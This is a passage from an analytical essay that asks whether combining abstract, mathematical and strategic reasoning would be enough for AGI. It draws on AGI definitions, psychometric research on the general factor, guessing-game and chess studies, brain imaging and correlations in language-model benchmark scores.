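# Would Combining Abstract, Mathematical and Strategic Reasoning Be Enough for Artificial General Intelligence?

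## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches the breadth and level of human cognitive ability. AI systems have become strong at several distinct kinds of reasoning: abstract (inferring the rule behind an unfamiliar puzzle), mathematical (proving theorems) and strategic (playing well against opponents). One informal view is that combining these abilities in one system would produce AGI. Nobody seems to have defended exactly this claim in print, so anyone assessing it has to reconstruct the argument, and the assessment depends heavily on what the claim's terms mean.

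Most of the systems in question are language models, programs that learn from a very large body of text to predict the next piece of text. Developers can fine-tune such a model by training it further on a smaller set of examples that suit some purpose. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns from the rewards and penalties that follow. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems.

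### A problem for each mode of reasoning

Abstract reasoning means finding the rule behind a few unfamiliar examples and applying it to a new case. Suppose a page shows three pairs of small grids. In the first pair, the left grid has a red square in the top row, and the right grid has a red square at the bottom of the same column. In the second pair, two blue squares make the same move. In the third, a green square starts high above a grey one in the left grid and sits directly on top of it in the right grid. The solver has to draw the missing partner of a fourth grid. The first two pairs fit the rule "move coloured squares to the bottom row", but the third does not. All three fit the rule "coloured squares fall until something stops them".

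François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) introduced a benchmark of puzzles like this one, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Every puzzle is new, so a system cannot prepare by memorising answers, and the solver needs only what people pick up in childhood, such as counting and simple geometry. *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024) said that no AI system could solve ARC, but *PotARCin* (2026) describes the first version as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models score close to the maximum. Harder versions have followed. *PotARCin* also raises a doubt about what those scores measure. Abstract reasoning is supposed to consist in having the rule, and a solver who draws one correct grid may not have the rule in a form that carries over to closely related cases.

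Mathematical reasoning means deriving results about quantities and formal structures by calculation and proof. For example, adding up the odd numbers in order gives 1, 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. Someone who notices that these totals are all square numbers has reasoned abstractly, but has seen the pattern in only four cases. A proof shows that it always holds. If the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², then adding the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, gives *n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)², so the pattern also holds for the first *n* + 1 odd numbers. Since it holds for *n* = 1, it holds for every *n*.

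The contrast is between induction, which draws probable conclusions from observations, and deduction, which draws certain conclusions from true premises. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists both among human cognitive abilities. Its entry for mathematical reasoning is narrower than the definition above, covering only calculations and operations, and it lists the use of mathematics to solve problems separately. The wider sense is relevant here because the mathematical feats that lead people to expect AGI are mostly proofs and hard problems rather than calculations. Mathematical reasoning also overlaps with abstract reasoning. *Brain in a Vat* (2023), a paper on what language models then lacked, says that abstract reasoning puzzles typically rest on high-level mathematical principles.

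Strategic reasoning means choosing actions whose outcome depends on what other agents will choose. Economists study it with a game in which each player writes down a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. Players who ignore the others might write anything, so their numbers average 50. Someone who expects the others to play that way should write two thirds of 50, about 33. Someone who expects everyone to write 33 should write 22, and someone who expects everyone to write 22 should write 15. A player who thinks *k* steps ahead writes 50 × (2/3)^*k*. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) gives examples of this reasoning. A player one step ahead expects the others to choose about 50 to 55 and proposes 35. A player two steps ahead starts from a guess of 60, expects everybody to play 40 in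 response, and proposes two thirds of 40.

The purely mathematical answer to the game is 0. No average can exceed 100, so the target can't exceed 67, and nobody has a reason to guess higher than that. If nobody does, the target can't exceed 44, and the argument repeats until only 0 is left. If everyone writes 0, no one gains by writing something else, so 0 is what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The proof is sound, but it assumes that all the players are perfectly rational and know that the others are too. In an ordinary group, a player who writes 0 will usually lose. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) summarizes experiments in which people most often think one or two steps ahead, which puts their guesses at 33 or 22 and the target somewhere between 15 and 22.

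So the skill lies in judging the other players. Kader and Lee (2024), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, define strategic reasoning as choosing the best course of action by predicting and adapting to what others do. One model of human play they use allows the other players to differ in how many steps ahead they think. A player two steps ahead might suppose that 40% of the others guess at random and 60% think one step ahead. The expected average is then 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3, or 40, and the best guess is about 27 instead of 22. The arithmetic is trivial, but the player must first estimate the percentages, which arithmetic can't supply.

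Kader and Lee also had six language models play the game. They first asked the models about the rules and told them what the other players had chosen. All six understood the rules and picked a suitable reply. The models differed when they had to predict the other players' choices. Three were reasoning models, which their developers had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in steps before answering. On average, these thought at least one to two levels further ahead than the three standard models. Kader and Lee add that later standard models are capable of such reasoning, so the gap is specific to the generation they tested. The results still show that a system can know the rules and respond correctly to known moves without being very good at predicting what other players will do.

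*TMGBench* (2024), a benchmark made up of games, also distinguishes strategic reasoning from other kinds on the grounds that what opponents will do is uncertain and the situation changes as they act. Working out the sum of the odd numbers, by contrast, does not change them.

### What counts as AGI

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can serve in nearly any operation that would otherwise need a human mind. The phrase's common use has a separate origin. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title too controversial, and Shane Legg suggested "Artificial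 General Intelligence". (Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date this to 2001.) Goertzel had misgivings about "general" because every real system will be better at some kinds of problems than at others. The book's definition included the ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown to the system when it was created. None of the three modes of reasoning obviously includes that ability, except perhaps abstract reasoning.

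Several definitions now compete, and the claim fares differently under each.

The most common approach compares an AI system with a human mind, ability by ability. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require AGI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", which they divide into ten components. Two of these, mathematics and what they call on-the-spot reasoning, cover most of the three modes. On-the-spot reasoning includes ARC-type puzzles and theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, which strategic reasoning draws on. The other eight components include vision, hearing and the long-term storage of new memories. Burnell and colleagues also list ten abilities, though not the same ten, and hypothesise that a system with a significant weakness in any one of them would fail at some real-world tasks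 that most people can do. On either account, a system with only the three modes is not AGI. The claim can be true only if a system that combines the three modes would also have the remaining abilities, for example because the language models inside it already have them.

OpenAI's charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, instead defines AGI by the work it can do, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". (Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, keeps the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not repeat the definition.) A system that could not recognize rhythm would score lower under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition but might still meet the charter's, which lists no required abilities. Their definition also leaves out motor skills, and plenty of valuable work is physical, so a system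 could match an educated adult's cognitive abilities and still fall short of the charter's definition. Under the charter, whether the three modes would suffice depends on how much paid work requires only finding patterns, calculating and anticipating other people.

Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew and how much experience it needed. If two programs play chess equally well, but one needed a hundred games to learn and the other a million, the first is more intelligent, other things being equal. Knoop and Chollet compare skill to a road network and intelligence to a road-building company, which can extend the network to new places.

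Under Chollet's definition, whether the three-mode claim holds depends on what the modes are. If they are fixed skills that a system acquired in training, combining them gives the system more skills but not the ability to acquire new ones, so the claim fails. The same objection applies to any collection of fixed skills. If "abstract reasoning" instead means the ability to pick up any new rule from a handful of examples, it comes close to being general intelligence by itself, and it is unclear what the mathematical and strategic modes add.

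The same machine can meet one of these definitions and fail another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, points out that a system could exceed the educated adult on tasks that need a lot of knowledge and still score near the bottom on novel puzzles. It also warns that a test built around one class of abstraction puzzle, as in Chollet's approach, may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles. Models have nearly saturated the first version of ARC, which gives this concern some support, because either those models are close to general intelligence or the puzzles measured something narrower.

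### Being AGI and leading to it

"Enough" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the combined system would itself be AGI, or that it would lead to AGI by building what it lacks or helping people build it.

A system could have all three modes at a high level and still be unable to retain anything it learned the day before. On most definitions, this is a serious objection to the claim that such a system would be AGI. The objection may not matter if the claim is only that the system would lead to AGI, since a system that reasons well enough might help to design the missing memory. Hendrycks and colleagues allow for this possibility. They define "Recursive AI" as an AI that can carry out all AI research and development by itself and so create markedly more advanced systems, and they list it separately from AGI, among the types of AI that may arrive before or after it.

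The two versions need different evidence. Showing that a system *is* AGI requires tests across the range of human abilities. Whether it would *lead* to AGI depends on whether the three modes are enough for doing AI research, and good scores in mathematics or games are only partial evidence of that. The second version also risks being trivially true, since even pocket calculators help AI researchers and nobody would call them enough for AGI. The claim therefore needs a threshold, for instance that the system could do most of the remaining work itself. Without one, a defender of the strong version who is shown that something is missing can retreat to a version that almost nothing could refute.

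### Near relatives in print

The best-known related idea comes from *The Society of Mind* (1986) by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Minsky pictured the mind as a great many simple processes, called agents, which are not intelligent on their own but produce intelligence through the way they work together. He therefore shared the belief that generality can come from non-general parts, but his parts are tiny and very numerous. An ability as broad as mathematical reasoning would itself be a large society of agents, and he gives no reason to think that three such societies would make a mind.

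Silverton Consulting's blog post *Sorry seem to be on an AGI bent this month…* (2021) comes closer to the claim's wording. It suggests that AGI may require a number of distinct reasoning and planning techniques to be "stitched together", assuming that AGI follows the human design, which the post calls "not a given". *System 2 Reasoning for Human-AI Alignment* (2024) similarly says that AGI must integrate what psychologists call System 1 (fast, intuitive thinking) and System 2 (slow, deliberate thinking). Both works hold that the combination is necessary, which doesn't imply that it is sufficient.

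Knoop and Chollet go further and divide the mind differently. They write that all cognition arises from combining two forms of abstraction. One involves comparing things by degree of similarity and underlies perception and intuition. The other involves finding exact matches of structure, as when a programmer notices that two pieces of code do the same job, and they associate it with reasoning, planning and mathematics. Abstract, mathematical and strategic reasoning would seem to belong largely to this second form. If so, combining the three would leave out the first.

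### The argument in premises

For the stronger version of the claim, on which the combined system would itself be AGI, the argument has to run roughly like this:

1. Developers can build abstract, mathematical and strategic reasoning separately, each to a high level.
2. A system that contains all three can use them jointly.
3. Together, the three cover what general intelligence needs.
4. Therefore, a system that combines them would be AGI.

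The premise that the modes can be built separately could be false in two ways. The three modes might be a single ability, in which case there is nothing to combine and the advice is just to strengthen that ability. Or they might be distinct but depend on each other so heavily that nobody can develop one to a high level without the others. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that advanced mathematical problems require on-the-spot reasoning as well as mathematical ability, which hints at the second possibility.

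Joint use means solving one problem that needs several modes, with each mode using the others' results. For example, suppose the organisers of the guessing game keep the fraction secret and publish only the results of three earlier rounds: an average of 60 with a target of 30, an average of 44 with a target of 22, and an average of 50 with a target of 25. The player has to infer that the fraction is one half, work out that successive levels of play now give guesses of 25 and 12.5, and decide how far ahead the others will think. That decision depends on how hard the fraction was to spot. If it was hard, most of the others have missed it and will guess around 50, so 25 is a good answer. If it was easy, they will write 25 themselves, and the player should write 12 or 13.

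A system might tackle this with three specialists, components that are each strong in one mode and weak elsewhere, and a selector that decides which specialist gets each problem. If the selector passes the whole problem to one specialist, the system fails, because no specialist can finish alone. The specialists have to exchange partial results, and the strategic one has to understand the puzzle well enough to judge how hard other people would find it. Putting all three in one system does not guarantee that they can do these things.

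The coverage premise depends most on the definition of AGI. It looks weakest when the standard is the full range of human abilities, and it is harder to judge when the standard is valuable work. The "lead to AGI" version of the claim does not need this premise. It relies instead on the premise that the combined system could build whatever is missing or help people build it, which might be true even if much is missing.

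## Whether the three modes are separate abilities in people

The argument's first premise is that developers can build the three modes separately. For more than a century, psychologists have studied the related question of whether a person who is good at one kind of thinking tends to be good at others and, if so, whether a single ability is responsible. Intelligence tests contain both abstract and numerical problems, so there is plenty of evidence about those two modes. There is less evidence about strategic reasoning, and most of it comes from games.

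### The general factor

Researchers usually study whether abilities are separate by giving many people several tests and calculating the correlation between each pair of tests. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that neither helps to predict the other. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) describes it as perhaps the most replicated result in all of psychology.

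The table below shows the pattern for four tests, using invented numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. Matrix puzzles are grids of shapes with one piece missing. In number series, the test-taker works out the next number in a sequence.

| | Matrix puzzles | Number series | Vocabulary | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix puzzles | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Number series | 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
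| Vocabulary | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Reading | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |

Factor analysis is a family of techniques for describing such a table with fewer dimensions than tests. Principal component analysis, a closely related technique, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between people. If each test is scaled to have a variance of 1, the total variance is 4. The first component here weights all four tests equally, and its share is the sum of any row: 1 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 2.2, or 55%. The second component contrasts the puzzles with the verbal tests and captures 1 + 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 1, or 25%. The other two capture 10% each. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in real data.

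Psychologists call this dominant dimension the general factor, or *g*. Kovacs and Conway stress that any table with only positive correlations yields a general factor, as a matter of algebra. The existence of *g* is therefore less informative than it sounds, and the positive correlations are what need explaining.

Spearman thought that *g* was a single cause affecting every test, and that whatever else influenced a score was specific to that test. If *g* is the only thing two tests share, the correlation between them equals the product of their separate correlations with *g*. The correlations should therefore satisfy (matrix puzzles with number series) × (vocabulary with reading) = (matrix puzzles with vocabulary) × (number series with reading). In the table, the first product is 0.36 and the second is 0.09. The prediction also fails on real data, because tests of similar kinds correlate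 more strongly than a single factor allows.

In 1938 Louis Thurstone proposed the opposite view, that people have several "primary mental abilities" that are uncorrelated with one another. If he had been right, every 0.3 in the table would be 0. His view didn't fit the data either. Later researchers mostly settled on hierarchies, in which groups of similar tests have their own factors and those factors correlate. In the table, a puzzle factor and a verbal factor that correlate at 0.5 would reproduce all the numbers, since 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The general factor sits above these two factors and accounts for the 0.5 correlation between them.

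### Where abstract and mathematical reasoning sit

A widely used hierarchy is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after the psychologists whose models it merges. It puts *g* at the top, a set of broad abilities in the middle and many narrow ones at the bottom. The two broad abilities most relevant here are fluid reasoning, which is the ability to solve new problems without relying on prior learning, and crystallized ability, which is the use of acquired knowledge and skills. Others include visual-spatial ability, short-term memory and processing speed.

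Fluid reasoning covers matrix puzzles, the human tests most like ARC, and at least part of mathematical reasoning. *The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) lists both matrix tests and solving mathematical problems as typical measures of it. Kovacs and Conway cite a study in which inductive reasoning, measured with matrix puzzles and number series, correlated perfectly with the fluid factor. They also cite a review of 14 studies in which the fluid factor was either indistinguishable from *g* or correlated with it at 0.93 to 0.99. On this evidence, abstract reasoning and rule-finding with numbers are barely separate in people.

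Mathematics also depends on learned facts and procedures, however, and in this respect it is separate from abstract reasoning. Average scores on intelligence tests rose over the twentieth century (the Flynn effect). Gains on matrix puzzles were as high as 15 IQ points per generation, but gains on vocabulary and mental arithmetic, which Kovacs and Conway class as crystallized, were only 2 or 3 points in half a century. Whatever made people better at abstract puzzles did very little for their arithmetic. Writing a proof takes both fluid reasoning, to find an unfamiliar argument, and crystallized knowledge, to use existing theorems. Hendrycks and colleagues, who base their definition of AGI on the same theory, likewise score mathematics separately from on-the-spot reasoning.

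How separate the abilities look also depends on who takes the tests. The general factor accounts for more of the variance among low scorers than among high scorers. The combination claim concerns high levels of each mode, so if machines resembled people in this respect, correlations from the general population would overstate how closely the modes are related at those levels.

### Why a general factor need not be one ability

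Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, a statistical regularity in test scores, from psychological *g*, a single capacity proposed as its cause. The regularity is well established, but a single capacity is one of several possible explanations, and the others have different implications for whether the three modes are separable.

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can arise from many independent processes if each test draws on a sample of them. Suppose there are 20 independent mental processes and each test in the invented table uses 10 of them equally. Two tests that share 6 processes will then correlate at 0.6, and two that share 3 will correlate at 0.3. One can assign the processes so that every pair of tests has the right overlap and no process belongs to all four tests. This reproduces the table above exactly, including the first component of 55%, without any general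 ability. Bartholomew and colleagues, whom Kovacs and Conway quote, proved that "there is no statistical means of distinguishing between the two" explanations, a general factor and Thomson's sampling. Researchers need evidence from outside the correlations to choose between them.

Kovacs and Conway offer a more specific account, process overlap theory. They argue that a test item requires some processes specific to its content, such as handling numbers or rotating shapes, and some executive processes shared by many kinds of items. Executive processes include keeping a goal in mind, ignoring distractions and suppressing an obvious but wrong response. One of their examples is the series 2, 4, 8, with 9, 12, 14 and 20 as the answer choices. The obvious answer, 16, is not among them, so the solver has to drop the doubling rule and notice that the differences grow by two, which gives 14. Test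 makers classify this item as numerical reasoning and matrix puzzles as figural reasoning, yet scores on the two correlate strongly. According to the theory, they correlate because both kinds of item require the same processes of suppressing first guesses and searching for a rule.

In the theory, a strong process can make up for a weak one in the same domain, but not for one in another domain. For each domain *d*, the model adds up the person's scores on the relevant processes, adjusted for the item's difficulty, and turns the sum *S* into a probability of success, *p* = e^*S* / (1 + e^*S*). The probability of solving the whole item is the product of these probabilities. For example, someone with a 50% chance of meeting an item's executive demands and a 90% chance of meeting its numerical demands has a 45% chance of solving it. Perfect numerical skill would raise that only to 50%, while raising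 the executive figure to 90% would give 81%. Executive processes therefore act as a bottleneck. People with weak executive processes fail many kinds of test for the same reason, which would explain why the general factor is stronger at lower levels of ability.

Some experiments support this. John Duncan and colleagues asked people to read out letters from one of two streams on a screen and to switch to the other stream at a cue. Some people ignored the cue, even though they could repeat the instruction correctly afterwards. Almost everyone who scored more than one standard deviation below average on a fluid reasoning test made this error, but it was rare among people who scored above average. Prompting them about the error on each trial brought their performance up to normal, so they had understood the task but failed to keep the goal active. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working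 Memory Capacity* (2023) reports that people do worse on matrix puzzles when researchers burden the executive part of working memory (the system that holds information in mind during a task), but not when they burden its verbal or visual storage.

Kovacs and Conway (2019) conclude that IQ is an index of specific abilities, not a measure of one general ability. It resembles an index of general health, which summarises the condition of many organs without causing it. Arthur Jensen, who defended a causal *g*, agreed that *g* is not a mental process, but thought it reflected some property affecting all mental processes, such as their speed. The best candidates for this property so far explain little of the variance in *g*. Kovacs and Conway consider the integrity of the brain's white matter, the fibres that connect its regions, a promising candidate, but it accounts for only about 10%.

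Han van der Maas and colleagues suggested a third explanation, that abilities start out independent and become correlated because each one helps the others develop. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* explains that they borrowed equations from ecology, where populations affect one another's growth. In a simple version with two abilities, each would reach its own limit, *K*₁ or *K*₂, if it developed alone, but each also gains a fraction *m* of the other's level. Growth stops when the two levels, *x*₁ and *x*₂, satisfy *x*₁ = *K*₁ + *mx*₂ and *x*₂ = *K*₂ + *mx*₁. If the limits vary independently and equally from person to person, the finished abilities still have a correlation of 2*m*/(1 + *m*²), which is about 0.38 when *m* is 0.2.

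This account, called mutualism, differs from the others in predicting that people who start out better at one skill will improve more at another. Rogier Kievit and colleagues tested this in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (2017). They studied 785 people aged 14 to 25 and tested 566 of them twice, about a year and a half apart on average. People who started with larger vocabularies gained more on matrix puzzles, which test abstract reasoning, and people who started with better matrix scores gained more vocabulary. Mutualism fitted the data better than a model with a single general factor. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019) found the same pattern in 227 children aged 6 to 8, in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*. Both studies are observational, so something unmeasured, such as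 good teaching, might be driving both kinds of gain. They also cover only vocabulary and abstract reasoning, so the same may or may not hold for mathematics and strategy.

All three explanations are compatible with the same table of correlations, but they have different implications for the first premise. If a single ability underlies *g*, there would be little to combine. If mutualism is correct, each mode would be harder to develop alone. If Kovacs and Conway are right, the modes have separate parts but share executive processes, and a system without those processes would fail at all three modes however good its specialised parts were.

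### Strategic reasoning in chess and guessing games

Strategic reasoning is not among the broad abilities listed above, so evidence on it has to come from comparing test scores with performance in games. Chess is convenient because players are rated on their results. Burgoyne and colleagues combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants and found that chess skill correlated at 0.24 with fluid reasoning, 0.22 with acquired knowledge, 0.25 with short-term memory and 0.24 with processing speed. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance the two measures have in common, so each of these abilities accounts for only about 5 or 6% of the differences in chess skill.

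Numerical ability correlated more strongly with chess skill, at 0.35, which accounts for 12% of the variance. The correlation for visual-spatial ability was only 0.13, which is surprising for a board game. Burgoyne and colleagues suggest that chess and mathematics may be related because both involve assessing a problem and then working out a sequence of steps to a desired result. Still, numerical ability left 88% of the variance in chess skill unexplained. Measurement error can't explain much of that, since chess ratings and intelligence tests are both fairly reliable.

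The correlation between chess skill and fluid reasoning was 0.32 in samples of unranked players and 0.14 in samples of ranked players. Chess skill may depend less on general reasoning as players gain expertise, but the ranked players also varied less in skill than chess players in general, which lowers any correlation. In addition, nearly all the unranked players were young and took a chess test, while the ranked players included all the adults and had competition ratings. Burgoyne and colleagues say they cannot separate these influences with their data.

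A low correlation with chess is also ambiguous evidence about strategic reasoning in general. It could mean that anticipating an opponent is a separate ability, or equally that chess skill is largely knowledge of chess, which even excellent reasoners lack if they have never studied the game. Guessing games reduce this problem because most people haven't practiced them.

In *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, Gill and Prowse (2016) gave 780 students a 60-question test of matrix puzzles and divided them into higher- and lower-scoring halves within each session. The students then played ten rounds of a guessing game in groups of three. In each round, the player whose number was closest to 70% of the group's average won $6. As in the two-thirds game, the only Nash equilibrium is for everybody to choose 0. After each round, the players saw the others' choices.

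In the first round, the high scorers chose 42.9 on average and the low scorers 43.6, a gap that could easily be due to chance. By the tenth round, groups made up entirely of high scorers were choosing 4.3 on average, against 8.2 in groups of low scorers. In the last two rounds, all three players chose 0 in 29% of cases in the high-scoring groups and 13% in the low-scoring groups. So skill at abstract puzzles was associated with faster learning about other people's play, but gave no measurable advantage in the first round. That may not be true in general, because Gill and Prowse cite other studies in which people with higher cognitive ability chose lower numbers even in a single round.

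The mixed groups reveal more about what strategic reasoning involves. There, high and low scorers chose almost the same numbers on average, but the high scorers earned $3.56 more over the ten rounds, in a game that paid players $20 on average. Their advantage must therefore have come from choosing the right number at the right time. Gill and Prowse also fitted a model of how many steps ahead people think. In it, high scorers thought further ahead when their opponents were also high scorers, while low scorers did not adjust to their opponents' ability.

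Personality seems to matter as well as puzzle-solving ability. Gill and Prowse measured the personalities of 270 of the students. Agreeable and emotionally stable students chose numbers closer to the equilibrium and earned more, even after allowing for their puzzle scores. The effect of cognitive ability was about 75% larger than that of personality, but neither estimate changed much when the other was taken into account. Gill and Prowse suggest that agreeableness may help students predict other players, since research has connected it with theory of mind, but they did not measure theory of mind themselves.

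It is also unclear whether strategic reasoning is a single ability. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to stop and take the larger share of a pot or let it grow and pass the choice to the other player. If the first player reasons backwards from the last turn, they should stop immediately. Chess players practise this kind of reasoning constantly, and Gill and Prowse describe two studies of whether it helps them in the centipede game. In the first, by Palacios-Huerta and Volij, 69% of the chess players who moved first stopped at once, including all of the grandmasters. In a close replication by Levitt, List and Sadoff, 4% stopped at once, and none of the grandmasters did. These conflicting results leave it unclear whether strategic skill in chess carries over to other strategic games.

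### Evidence from the brain

Test scores show which abilities vary together across people. Brain damage can show whether one ability survives the loss of another in the same person. A single case is weak evidence, because if a patient fails at number problems but can still solve matrix puzzles, the number problems may have been harder. A second patient with the opposite pattern rules out that explanation. Neuropsychologists call such a pair a double dissociation.

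Kovacs and Conway cite double dissociations between verbal and spatial abilities, and between fluid and crystallized ones. They regard these as strong evidence against a single ability used on every test, because damage to such an ability should affect performance on all of them. Neither dissociation separates the three modes, although the second supports the distinction between solving new problems and using learned mathematics.

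The ability to calculate can also be lost largely on its own. Some patients with this condition, called acalculia, still reason well about other things. Other patients have lost much of their language but can still calculate. But calculation is only one part of mathematical reasoning, and it has parts of its own. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* (2023) reviews brain-scanning studies in which estimating an answer, calculating it exactly and recalling it from memory each involved somewhat different brain regions. Understanding the principles of arithmetic also produced a different pattern of activity from carrying out computations. Losing the ability to multiply therefore wouldn't show that a patient had lost mathematical reasoning as a whole, since the patient may still be able to follow a proof.

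Brain imaging supports both sides. Duncan gave the name "multiple-demand network" to a set of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes, towards the front and the upper back of the brain, that become active in many different kinds of demanding tasks. This suggests that different modes share brain mechanisms. Kovacs and Conway cite a large review with similar results, which covered studies of many intelligence tests and of games including chess. The regions active in most studies were typically frontal and parietal. But no region was active in every study, so the review did not locate general intelligence in any one part of the brain.

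Other studies have looked for brain regions specific to mathematics. For *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, Amalric and Dehaene (2016) scanned professional mathematicians and equally qualified people from other fields while they judged whether statements were true. Dehaene (2017) reports that the study compared 15 mathematicians with 15 specialists in the humanities and social sciences, and that participants had to judge quickly and by intuition. According to the description accompanying the study's brain maps on NeuroVault, advanced mathematical statements activated the same frontal, parietal and lower temporal regions in the mathematicians whether they concerned algebra, analysis, topology or geometry. The other participants did not show this pattern. The regions active in the mathematicians did not overlap with the classical language areas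 of the left hemisphere.

The parietal part of this network includes the intraparietal sulcus, the region researchers report most often in basic number tasks, according to *The brain-structural correlates of mathematical expertise*. Advanced mathematics may thus build on a much older sense of number. In *Cortical circuits for mathematical knowledge*, Amalric and Dehaene (2018) reviewed three imaging studies and rejected the idea that the brain stores mathematical knowledge in the same general system as knowledge of history, geography or famous people. Children seem to have a version of the network before they start school. In *Initial organization and progressive expansion of the math-responsive brain network*, Morfoisse, Becuwe and colleagues (2026) followed children from preschool into elementary school and found that schooling refined a basic arrangement that was already there.

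This is good evidence that mathematical thought is distinct from language and general knowledge. It is much weaker evidence that mathematical reasoning is distinct from abstract reasoning, because the comparison was with non-mathematical statements, not matrix puzzles. The multiple-demand network also lies in frontal and parietal regions. The scans don't show how the abilities depend on each other either. In Scientific American's *How Does a Mathematician's Brain Differ from That of a Mere Mortal?*, the neuroscientist Daniel Ansari points out that nobody yet knows whether mathematical expertise changes how people do arithmetic or arithmetic lays the foundation for expertise. He suggests teaching advanced concepts to non-mathematicians to find out.

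For strategic reasoning, Gill and Prowse mention a study by Coricelli and Nagel in which people played the guessing game against other people or against a computer. Playing against people activated brain regions that researchers commonly associate with theory of mind. The comparison suits the question well because the rules and the arithmetic stay the same and only the opponent changes. The result suggests that predicting people takes something more than calculation. It can't show that this extra ability works without calculation, and a player who couldn't do the arithmetic would presumably still lose.

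### From people to machines

Even a complete account of human abilities would leave open how abilities fit together in a machine. The general factor describes differences between people, and it depends on which people researchers compare. Kovacs and Conway remark that the last survivor of a meteor collision would still have cognitive abilities but would not have *g*, because nobody would be left to differ from. For the same reason, factor analysis can miss something that every solver needs. Their example is a matrix puzzle with coloured shapes, which requires colour vision to solve. Among people with normal sight, differences in colour vision have almost no effect on the scores, but in a group with impaired colour vision, they may become a major factor.

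A test given to people reveals little about the abilities that nearly all people share, such as remembering what happened yesterday, but a machine may lack one of these entirely. Abilities that go together in people can also be separate in machines. Chess programs play far better than any human but can do nothing else, while every human grandmaster can also use language. Conversely, a single training method might improve abilities that depend on different parts of the human brain. Scores on AI benchmarks also yield a general factor, but it could have quite different causes from the one in people, such as overlapping training data or newer models tending to be better at everything.

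## Whether the three modes are separate abilities in AI models

Under the first premise, two modes are separate in AI models if developers can greatly improve one without improving the other. The most direct test is to train a model in one mode and measure its performance in another. Researchers call any resulting improvement transfer. They have more often tested separateness indirectly, by checking whether models that score well on one benchmark also score well on others.

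The indirect evidence is easier to collect but harder to interpret. If scores in mathematics and in games were unrelated across models, the two skills would have to be largely separate. If the scores rise together, the models may have a shared ability, or companies may be working on both skills at once.

### A general factor in benchmark scores

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) applied the methods of intelligence research to the scores of 591 language models on the same 12 tests. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies. Every pair of tests correlated positively. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 between tests given to people, and the general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance in scores.

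Ilić and Gignac expected to find four narrower abilities beneath the general factor: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, specialised knowledge, and reading and writing. They found only one, a mixture of reading and specialised knowledge. Mathematics did not form a separate factor, and the test most closely tied to the general factor was a set of algebra, statistics and econometrics questions, which correlated with it at 0.96.

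This is weak evidence that abstract and mathematical reasoning are a single ability in language models, because the tests could hardly have separated them. Two of the three tests of fluid reasoning consisted of mathematical problems. In the third, HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short scene. HellaSwag scores correlated at 0.95 with scores on a reading comprehension test, but only at 0.45 and 0.58 with scores on the two mathematical tests, which were supposed to measure the same ability as HellaSwag. None of the 12 tests contained matrix puzzles or anything like ARC. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge this weakness and leave open whether their general factor reflects intelligence or only accumulated achievement.

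### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer asked whether the general factor changes as developers adopt new methods. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Companies rarely report every benchmark for every model, so only 42% of the cells in his table had a score. His main analysis used the 19 models with scores on all five of the following:

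- MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects
- GSM8K, school-level word problems in arithmetic
- MATH, competition mathematics
- HumanEval, short programming tasks
- GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions

The first component captured 90% of the variance in these scores. Some of that is due to time, because models released years apart differ on almost everything, so a sample spanning several years will show strong correlations even between unrelated skills. Krakauer therefore fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. The first component still captured 77% of the variance. Models that were unusually good for their date at one kind of task tended to be unusually good at the others.

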